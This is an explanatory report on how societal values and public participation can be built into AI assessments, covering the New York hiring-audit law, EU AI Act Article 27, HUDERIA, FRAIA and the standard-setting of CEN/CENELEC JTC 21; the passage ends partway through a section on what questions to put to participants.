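# Building societal norms and public participation into assessments of AI systems

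## What an AI assessment is and where value choices enter it

An AI assessment is a structured judgement of an AI system against stated criteria, made before the system goes into use or while it is running. The assessor may be a regulator, an independent auditor, a public institute or the deployer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, while the provider is the one that builds or sells it. Assessments matter because AI systems now help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat or a welfare payment, and a faulty system can repeat the same error in every case it handles.

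Some criteria require only measurement, such as how often a document scanner misreads a date of birth. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a misread date does, who suffers it, and what people will put up with in return for a faster service. Public participation in assessment means giving people outside the assessing organisation some influence over judgments about what is acceptable.

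### The main kinds of assessment

The terms for AI assessments are not settled. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute and the charity DataKind UK, found that people used two terms, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment", for four different practices. Computer scientists used "audit" for a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as whether a system's results differ by race, while compliance officers used it for a broad inspection modelled on a financial audit. "Impact assessment" could mean a forecast before launch or a study of effects afterwards. The vocabulary has since grown to include "conformity assessment" and "model evaluation".

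| Kind | What the assessor does | Usual assessor | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Works out whom a system may harm and how to reduce the harm | The deployer, or the body commissioning the system | Before use, with later updates |
| Audit | Checks a system or organisation against stated expectations | Outside auditors, regulators, researchers, journalists; sometimes an internal team | Mostly during use, though some laws demand it earlier |
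| Conformity assessment | Checks that a product meets legal requirements | The provider, in some cases with an outside body | Before the product reaches the market |
| Model evaluation | Measures what a model can do or tends to do | The developer, a public institute or a testing firm | Before or after release |

Canada's impact assessment is the simplest form of the forecasting kind. The official responsible for an automated decision system fills in an online questionnaire about the reasons for the project, the stakes of the decisions and the vulnerability of the people it serves. The resulting risk level determines what else the department must do. The European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The Act also requires conformity assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that high-risk products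 must pass this assessment and carry the CE mark before sale, and that monitoring continues afterwards.

*Impact Matters!* (2026) adopts a definition of auditing centred on the "evaluation of articulated expectations", with accountability as the aim, so someone must first articulate those expectations. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an evaluation as the underlying test of a model's capabilities, propensities or risks, and an audit as the formal process around it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold. Although evaluation produces measurements, it also involves value choices, because a test designer decides which behaviours deserve a test and someone must decide what score is good enough before the result can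 support a verdict.

Studies of real effects also involve a choice about what to measure. In 2018 Stanford researchers evaluated a tool that gives child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score for each referral. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the researchers found moderately better accuracy in the cases staff chose to investigate, slightly worse accuracy in those they did not, and no large or consistent differences by race. They had measured accuracy, and noted that further work could examine how the results related to children's safety and wellbeing, although safety was the purpose of the service.

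### A hiring filter, from value to threshold

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs at a firm, and a software filter passes 100 of the men and 70 of the women to a recruiter. A few terms distinguish the kinds of claims an assessor might make about this case.

A value is something people consider worth protecting, in this case equal treatment. A norm is a shared rule about what people or institutions should do, for instance that employers should not turn people away because of their sex. A right is a person's claim against others or against society, and anti-discrimination law turns part of this norm into a right. A preference is what somebody would choose; for example, the recruiter may want a short list and the applicant a human reader. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence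 of those things but a poor substitute for them. A survey finding that most applicants would accept the filter shows their preference, but not whether the filter treats them fairly.

The remaining terms belong to the assessor. A criterion is a requirement that a system can meet or fail, such as "the filter must not select one sex at a much lower rate than the other". An indicator is something observable that shows how far the system meets the criterion, and a threshold is the level at which it fails. A common indicator in hiring is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

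- men: 100 / 200 = 0.50
- women: 70 / 200 = 0.35
- impact ratio for women: 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

The usual American threshold is 0.80, the "four-fifths rule". *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) explains that a group's selection rate counts as adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate, and the employer must then show that the selection procedure relates to the job. The filter's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold.

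Engineers and philosophers who work on design use the term "value hierarchy" for the move from values through norms to design requirements. Delft Design for Values (2018), a research institute at Delft University of Technology, credits it to the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) treats values as objectives that conduct can promote to a greater or lesser degree, and norms as conditions that conduct either fulfils or does not. A pass mark is therefore always a simplification of the value behind it and may even fail to promote that value, so someone has to keep checking separately whether it does.

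### Choices that look technical

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Several provisions in the official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), determine who is protected and from what, although the document reads like accounting rules.

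The law uses the impact ratio as its indicator. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that this is practical because an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. The same paper points out that equal ratios do not show that the tool judges qualifications accurately or treats individuals without bias. A tool that selected applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1.0. Choosing the impact ratio therefore puts proportional results between groups ahead of accurate judgement of each person, and many people would want the order reversed, or both tested.

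The required comparisons cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), which starts from job seekers' own concerns about fairness, reports that these concerns extend well beyond gender and ethnicity, the attributes on which most fair-hiring algorithms focus. The city also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable because ratios from very small samples are unstable, but it means an audit may report no figures for the smallest minorities.

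The results of an assessment also depend on which stage of hiring it measures. The New York rules cover people who have applied for a specific position. They do not cover software that scans a bank of CVs or decides whom to invite to apply, so an audit would not flag a tool that never shows an advertisement to older women. Sharma and Molamohammadi find that regulations also leave it unclear whether an employer must satisfy the four-fifths rule at screening, at interview or at the final offer. Auditors have some choice over the data too. They may use records from a limited period if they explain why, or pool records from several employers who hire for different jobs, and the city sets no standard of statistical significance.

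The city requires the employer to publish the ratios but, in the department's words, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". It sets an indicator but no threshold for how much inequality is too much. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so that decision has passed from the legislature to employers, their lawyers and eventually the courts. Publication has also been patchy, with Sharma and Molamohammadi citing research in which only 5% of employers had posted the reports. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

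The four-fifths threshold is now the subject of open political dispute. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions within the US government, concluded that the commission's interpretations, including the guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pushed employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission then sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The filter's ratio is 0.70 under either view, but the two sides disagree about whether an unequal result that nobody intended is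 a wrong.

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) uses the term "normative ambiguity" for cases where the parties to a risk assessment disagree about which values, priorities or boundaries are legitimate, leaving no clear criteria. Assessors often avoid the disagreement by adopting whatever metric is available. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, object that this hides value choices in technical detail, where the public can no longer examine them. They are wary of regulation built around levels of risk because it can leave open the question "risk to what values?". They also don't think appealing to rights settles the matter, since rights and other public values can conflict and someone must still choose among them. They argue that this choice should be made through a democratic process.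 Fixed thresholds are still useful because they are easy to apply, firms can plan around them, and officials cannot adjust them to favor a friend. These same features make it important who sets the thresholds.

### Who has a claim to be heard

"The public" covers people with quite different claims. The general public is everyone who lives under the rules, including people whom a hiring filter will never screen. Their claim is the ordinary democratic one, because a public body that decides how much inequality a filter may produce is making policy on their behalf.

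Affected groups are people whose lives a system's outputs change, whether or not they use it. For example, applicants rejected by software are affected by it even though they never use it. Affected groups bear the system's errors and often know about failures that are missing from the deployer's records. Their interests can also differ from those of the majority, who may accept an error rate when the errors fall on others. A representative sample of the population therefore does not replace them, since a group that makes up 2% of the population would average one seat on a panel of fifty.

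Organised stakeholders are bodies with an interest in the system, such as vendors, employers, trade unions, professional associations and campaign groups. They have a claim to a say in the assessment because they hold information and some will have to carry out the assessor's decisions. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how unevenly power and knowledge are distributed in hiring. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how employers deploy them. Employers choose the vendor and the settings but cannot inspect the code. Applicants and unions can complain or contest a decision but have no access to the scoring methods or filtering criteria.

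The word "stakeholder" can hide these differences. *Designing for Values*, a textbook chapter, uses it for anyone a technology affects. That definition is broad, but a firm can still hold a "stakeholder consultation" with three vendors and an employers' federation without hearing from any job applicants. The categories overlap. A union may represent a company's existing staff well but have no mandate from the applicants the filter rejected.

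### Three reasons for participation

The most practical reason for public participation is to learn more about harms. *Democratizing AI*, Gilman's policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, describes the case of Joe Clark, a food-service worker who lost his job in the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. The state's website required him to upload identity documents but did not work fully on smartphones, which about a third of low-income people rely on for internet access. A test with a handful of claimants would have exposed the fault. Gilman also cites a 2008 National Academies volume, which found that participation in environmental decisions was associated, on average, with higher-quality, more legitimate results. That finding comes from another field and does not establish that participation caused the improvement, and Gilman stresses that the benefits depend on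 how well the process is run.

The second reason is legitimacy. People more readily trust a decision that they understand and could influence. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, announced that facial recognition would replace the tenants' keys. The tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman suggests that asking them first might have avoided the fight. Legitimacy is also the easiest of the three to fake, because an agency can hold hearings just to make a decision it has already taken look legitimate. Gilman warns that this breeds distrust, which leaves the agency worse off than if it had held no hearings.

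Another argument for participation is that the people affected have a right to it. Gilman calls it "a democratic right" and rejects the objection that the subject is too technical for lay people, because nobody needs to know how to build an algorithm to have a view on how it should affect their life. On this argument, people are owed a hearing even if the assessor learns nothing from it.

Finding harms, gaining legitimacy and respecting a right to be heard often appear together as reasons for participation, but they justify different kinds of participation. If the aim is only to find harms, interviews with twenty well-chosen claimants may work better than a public vote, and an assessor could stop once the interviews turned up nothing new. Legitimacy requires that outsiders can see what was asked and what changed as a result. A right to be heard is harder to satisfy because it belongs to each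 affected person or group, so a good outcome for the average user is not enough.

### Earlier models

The best-known legal requirement to study a project's consequences and hear from the public before going ahead comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before they approve, fund or undertake a major action that might significantly affect the environment, and the public has several chances to take part in the process. A 1994 executive order directed agencies to also consider effects on minority and low-income communities, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. Gilman describes these statements as the main model for proposals to require algorithmic impact assessments, and notes that the process has sometimes led agencies to abandon projects likely to meet public disapproval.

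A parallel tradition, technology assessment, developed around legislatures. Delft Design for Values divides it into three branches: advice to policymakers, public debate, and direct influence on how engineers shape a technology. In 1972, the US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment, the most famous institution in the advisory branch. Its analysts wrote long reports on subjects from energy to medicine, with help from advisory panels of experts and interested parties. Ordinary citizens had little part in this work. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

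In the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up to encourage public debate, adapted a format from American medicine in which a panel of doctors heard evidence on a treatment and tried to agree on a recommendation. The Board replaced the doctors with a small group of lay citizens who had no professional stake in the topic. The first of these consensus conferences, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Panel members spent preparatory weekends learning the subject and deciding what to ask, questioned experts in public, and then withdrew to write the conclusions themselves.

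## What laws, official methods and technical standards ask for

Most rules on AI impact assessment are modelled on environmental impact assessment but leave out its public hearings. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), does not oblige deployers to speak to the people a system will affect. Several official methods give participation a larger role, but they are usually voluntary.

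### Article 27, element by element

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page places the duty to carry out a FRIA on public bodies, on private entities that provide public services, and on any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, welfare and policing, but not critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. A city council that uses the hiring filter from the earlier example to recruit its own staff must therefore carry out a FRIA, while a private manufacturer that buys the same filter does not have to, even though hiring software is high-risk under the Act.

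The council's assessment must contain six elements.

| Element | What the council has to set out |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | Where the filter sits in recruitment and who acts on its results |
| (b) Time and frequency | How long the council means to use the filter, and how often |
| (c) People affected | The categories of people and groups the filter is likely to affect in this setting, for example older applicants or people with foreign qualifications |
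| (d) Risks | The specific harms those groups might suffer, given what the provider has disclosed |
| (e) Human oversight | How staff will supervise the filter, in line with the provider's instructions |
| (f) Response | What the council will do if a harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain |

The value choices are mostly in (c) and (d). If the officials who complete the form don't think of applicants who use screen readers, they won't list harms to those applicants, and no outsider has to check the list before the filter goes live. The article sets no threshold at which the council must abandon the plan. It also contains no test of proportionality (whether a benefit justifies the intrusion on people's rights), although European courts rely on that test to decide whether a restriction of a right is lawful.

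Once the assessment is complete, the council must notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) and submit the completed template. It doesn't need the authority's approval to start. The council may be exempt from notifying if a regulator has let a system into use early for exceptional reasons such as public security. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, so outsiders can learn something about most assessments, but only after they are complete.

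The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on its own earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The deployer must update the information when it considers that one of the elements has changed. However, a provider in another country is unlikely to know which groups apply for jobs with this council.

### Participation in Recital 96

Participation appears only in Recital 96, which says deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, both in the assessment and in the design of measures against harm. These stakeholders include representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself, so a council does not break the law by consulting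 nobody.

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have required deployers, except small firms, to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to give bodies such as equality authorities and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. Parliament and the member states' governments dropped this requirement in their final negotiations.

The Spanish consumer federation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), criticises the article for its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". CECU argues that meaningful participation requires the deployer to address the concerns people raise and explain its decisions. The deployer must also remain free to halt or refuse deployment if the system crosses a red line or if it cannot justify the infringement of rights as proportionate. CECU also wants discussion of the particular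 setting, not only a closed questionnaire. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), welcomed Article 27 but made ten recommendations, including stakeholder engagement throughout the process.

A binding duty to consult would be difficult for a small town that buys standard software and has few staff to run a consultation. Requiring every deployer to consult could also produce many token meetings, which Gilman says breed distrust. These are reasons to scale the duty to the risk rather than to leave it out. Parliament's version already exempted small firms.

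Deployers who want to do more than the minimum can find free guidance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, describes a five-phase process for public authorities. *Proposing PaFRIA* bases a participatory procedure on Recital 96.

### New dates and a draft template

Deployers now have longer to prepare. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of that year's amendments, gives the new start date for the Annex III rules as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the EU market by then come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. On this reading, the council could buy its filter in autumn 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years without a FRIA,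 provided the vendor did not substantially change it.

The amendments also seem to have changed how a FRIA relates to the data protection impact assessment many deployers must already carry out. In the earlier wording, the FRIA "shall complement" that assessment. In the version on RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* page, the deployer may instead refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in.

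On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and said it would aim for a balance of sectors, sizes and countries if too many applied. The final version will become an online form.

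Because the template will be compulsory, its questions will largely determine what deployers think about. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), and none of that article's six elements concerns consultation. A question about whom the deployer consulted would therefore add to the legal list. Including it would take little effort, and even if the answer were optional, a regulator could easily see which deployers had left it blank. The testing exercise is unlikely to produce a request for such a question, since the testers are deployers and not the people they assess.

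### The firmer duty in data protection law

EU data protection law goes further than the AI Act. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Under paragraph 9, the organisation must, "where appropriate", seek the views of data subjects (the people whose data it uses) or their representatives. It may limit this consultation to protect commercial or public interests or the security of its operations.

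Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017 makes it harder to avoid consulting people. An organisation should record its reasons if it decides not to ask for their views, or if it asks and then goes against the answers. The council would therefore have to at least consider asking job applicants about its filter. But the duty concerns the processing of their data, so a council could satisfy it with a survey about privacy that leaves out unequal selection rates. The duty also doesn't cover people whose data the system doesn't use, such as an applicant's children.

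### HUDERIA, step by step

The most detailed official method comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (HUDERIA) grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in London, and the organisation's AI committee adopted it on 28 November 2024. Companies and public bodies can use HUDERIA to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no legal force. A related treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, binds the states that ratify it and calls for risk management that considers, "where appropriate", the perspectives of people whose rights are at stake.

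Suppose a city is thinking of buying software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. HUDERIA would begin with a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The project team describes the system's purpose, its data, the part humans play and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors in the field of application (has this benefits office discriminated before?), in the design of the software, and in the way the city plans to use it. Next the team maps the possible harms and makes a first estimate of four things for each:

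- scale, meaning how serious the harm is;
- scope, meaning how many people it reaches and for how long;
- reversibility, meaning how far it is possible to restore people to their earlier situation;
- probability.

The analysis ends with a triage. The team can stop there if it finds that the software is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or drop the system if it judges it incompatible with human rights. To help the team decide, the methodology includes "zero questions", such as whether AI suits the problem at all, whether an existing process would do the job better, whether the effects would be equitable across groups, and whether the city has the staff and money to keep the risks down. Article 27 has no similar questions because it is written for deployers that already have a system and a purpose for it.

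The second element is the stakeholder engagement process, which has five steps. First, the team lists the groups that the system may affect or that may affect the system, and weighs their interests, rights and vulnerabilities. It should consider including people who face more than their share of the risk, who are especially vulnerable to harm, or who have little power over how the city designs and uses the software. Second, team members carry out a "positionality reflection", in which they ask how their own education, income and institution limit their perspective. Officials who have never claimed benefits, for example, might realise that they don't know what a stopped payment does to a household. Third, the team sets objectives for the engagement. Fourth, it chooses a method that fits the city's resources and people's needs, including the needs of those who are isolated or offline. Participants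 should get enough information to understand how the system might affect them, and named people or departments should be responsible for following up. Fifth, the team carries out the engagement and documents it.

In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could happen and estimates the four variables again in more depth. One refinement is "exposure", the proportion of a group that a system harms. The methodology's example is a model that allocates public benefits, to which people of low socioeconomic status may be highly exposed even if they are a small part of the population. The team then draws up a mitigation plan, including remedies for people who are harmed, and repeats the review as the system and its surroundings change.

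However, HUDERIA makes engagement optional. A team "can" consider running the process to improve its information, and a footnote leaves the final decision to the authorities or the project team. The default order is also a weakness, because the zero questions come up during COBRA, before engagement, and the team may already have decided that the software is worth having by the time it meets a claimant. The methodology allows users to change the order, and a city that took participation seriously would involve claimants before the triage.

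The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the resources for COBRA on 25 February 2026, according to the *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announcement. The methodology also describes forthcoming material for the engagement process, including questions for deciding which groups matter most and examples of engagement methods, but the February approval was for the COBRA resources.

### The Dutch and Catalan models

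The Netherlands had its own method before the AI Act existed. A team at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. FRAIA is a script for a discussion between people with different jobs. They discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm and which public values are at stake, then the data and the algorithm, and finally how staff will use the output.

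The fourth part of FRAIA covers fundamental rights in seven steps. The group identifies the rights the algorithm affects, checks for specific legislation, and judges how serious the infringement is. It then states the algorithm's aim and considers whether the algorithm would achieve it, whether a less intrusive means would work, and whether the aim outweighs the harm. Article 27 lacks this proportionality test. FRAIA suggests who should take part in discussing each set of questions, and its list includes interest groups and a citizen panel as well as lawyers and data scientists. However, an organisation can still hold the whole discussion among its own staff. In 2022, members of the Dutch parliament voted for a motion asking the government to make such assessments compulsory, but the motion is not a law.

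The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, launched a model in 2025 that works more like a risk register, in which the assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. Alessandro Mantelero, the law professor behind the model, told APDCAT in an interview that very few people have the expertise to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). He considers data protection officers the best candidates because many organisations already employ one and they know how to run impact assessments. Officers took part in the working group that developed the model and, with training, were able to do the assessments.

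DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined template of 64 pages, has a section for the opinion of data subjects in its data protection half, under necessity and proportionality. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that APDCAT has since released free desktop software for the method.

The Catalan approach is the easiest to carry out because one trained officer can do much of it with a form. But that officer also decides how much a harm matters to people whose lives may be very different from the officer's. FRAIA has a group make that judgement, and HUDERIA gives the fullest instructions for reaching outsiders, but both need more time and more people willing to take part.

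*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which advises EU-funded researchers, distinguishes two requirements. An AI system must be acceptable under the ethical values of the communities where it operates, and it must respect individuals' rights. This distinction helps in deciding what outsiders should contribute. Participation is the obvious way to learn about a community's values. Affected people can also explain what an infringement of a right would mean for them, but majority support for a system doesn't remove anyone's right not to suffer discrimination.

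### Canada and the United States

Canada's rules bind federal departments, not companies. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete the impact questionnaire described earlier and publish the result. Some questions are about consultation with people inside and outside government, and the answers count towards a mitigation score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. Consultation helps a department reach that threshold, but it can also earn points in other ways. The score depends on whether the department consulted, not on what people said or whether anything changed. A bill that would have regulated private companies' AI died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

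In a March 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration's budget office told US federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to use the feedback in their decisions. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025. The new one still requires impact assessments for "high-impact" AI and tells agencies to seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, but it no longer singles out underserved communities.

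Private deployers' duties come mainly from state and city laws, such as New York's audit law. Colorado shows how unstable these duties are. Its 2024 AI law, SB 205, required yearly impact assessments from deployers of high-risk systems in fields such as employment, lending and housing. The legislature first postponed the start to June 2026. It then passed SB 189 in 2026, which removes the impact assessment requirement from 1 January 2027, according to the software vendor Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*. SB 205 had not required deployers to consult affected groups, so those groups lost less from the change than it might seem.

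### How standards turn duties into requirements

Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems fall on providers and are worded generally. Data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must be "appropriate". Because providers cannot test a product against such general terms, the EU fills in the detail with harmonised standards, as it has done for physical products since 1985.

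The European Commission described how these standards are made in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and a technical committee drafts the standard. Any interested party can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, after which the national bodies vote. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat its product as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers.

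Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for AI. At the time of the reply, the Official Journal had not listed any harmonised standard for the AI Act, and this delay contributed to the later start date for the rules on high-risk systems.

The Commission's reviewers use a checklist from ordinary product regulation. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence of the company that makes it. It should also avoid interpreting the law. These rules work well for the strength of a bolt, but they conflict when the law requires "appropriate" accuracy. A committee interprets "appropriate" if it writes a figure into the standard, and leaves room for choice if it lets the provider set the figure.

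The Commission looked at whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI, could satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. It concluded that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their overall aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO management standards typically deal with uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. A company could manage risks to its own objectives very well and still treat job applicants unfairly.

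### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint JTC 21's experts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the Act and comment on drafts but don't write the standards or vote. EU rules also give a place to four European organisations that represent interests other than big business, and all four follow the AI work. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. ETUC, the trade union confederation, chairs a group on inclusiveness, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part.

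The EU pays for much of this. Its average yearly grants, which cover all standards work and not only AI, are €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The Commission accepts that these bodies still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of people who understand standards. Outsiders can follow developments through ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

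It is hard to tell who is in the majority. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission holds no official statistics but cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance because it combines four quite different groups, and "independent" might include consultants with industry clients. National bodies also cast the final vote, so the number of experts is a poor measure of power.

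### Should such a body settle questions of rights?

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary when she opened the inquiry, the group alleged that big technology companies prevail in JTC 21 and that the public cannot see who the members are, whom they represent or what their minutes contain. The group relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in free access to them. It argued that if standards are law, the principles of lawmaking should apply to the people who write them, including rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's expert groups.

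In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC credits the European standardisation system with more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades, but considers it poorly equipped for newer problems such as the risks of AI to consumers.

In its defence, the Commission argues that turning legal duties into specifications takes technical knowledge, much of which is in industry, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. It also considers the safeguards adequate, because it reviews each standard before it has legal effect, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object afterwards. It defends the secrecy of working papers on the grounds that a draft is not yet law and that releasing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

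The argument from expertise is strong for questions of measurement, because engineers who build hiring filters know best how to test them reliably. It is much weaker for deciding how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, where an engineer has no more authority than a job applicant. The Commission's review doesn't fully solve this problem, because the Commission says it checks standards against the law but may not interfere in their technical content. If the law's only criterion is the word "appropriate", standards with many different figures could pass.

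One remedy would be for a publicly accountable body to set the acceptable level and for the committee to work out how to measure it. The Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" where standards fall short, though the Commission said in its reply that it had no plans to do so. The Act also provides for an Advisory Forum where outside interests can be heard. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. However, the forum can only give advice, and only the national bodies vote on standards.

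In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that the lack of access to minutes and membership was a significant issue, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights. Her letter, reproduced in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the court had not yet ruled on access to such documents. On 25 November she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the substance was meaningful, and that it was working to bring in more of civil society. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies to make their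 procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

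## Deciding what to ask, when to ask it and who is affected

HUDERIA's default order allows people to join an assessment after the project team has settled on a system. At that stage they can improve the plan but have little chance of stopping it, however well the organisers run the meetings. Before inviting anyone, assessors therefore have to decide what to ask, when to ask it, how much influence to offer and whom to approach.

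### What to ask

Organisers can ask whether to use a system, under what conditions to use it, or how to tune it. The question they choose determines which answers people can give about the city's proposed software for picking out benefit claims for fraud checks.

| Question | Answers it allows | Answers it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Should the city use software to choose which claims to check? | Yes, no, or another approach, such as random checks or clearer forms | Few, provided people know how the office chooses claims now |
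| Under what conditions may the city use it? | Limits, such as no stopped payment until a caseworker has spoken to the claimant | A plain refusal, unless the organisers offer it |
| How should the city set the software? | Numbers, such as how many honest claims it may flag for each fraudulent one | Refusal, other approaches and most limits on use |

A narrow question can also make people appear to support a system when they were asked only how it should be set. If claimants are asked how many honest claims the software may flag for each fraudulent one, and most choose two rather than ten, the results will show only a preference for the lower limit. Some of those claimants may still want no software at all.

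Asking whether an agency should use an AI system at all can also bring out narrower suggestions, such as how to reduce the system's harms. Stapleton (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, reports on seven workshops about whether American child-welfare agencies should use predictive risk models. The 35 participants had experienced the child-welfare system or worked in it. They worried that the models perpetuate existing problems and suggested low-tech and no-tech alternatives. They also suggested better uses of data and ways to reduce the models' harms, and an agency could adopt these suggestions even if it kept its model. The researchers openly sympathized with communities that might oppose the agencies, so the study is better evidence of the views a broad question can bring out than of how common each view is.

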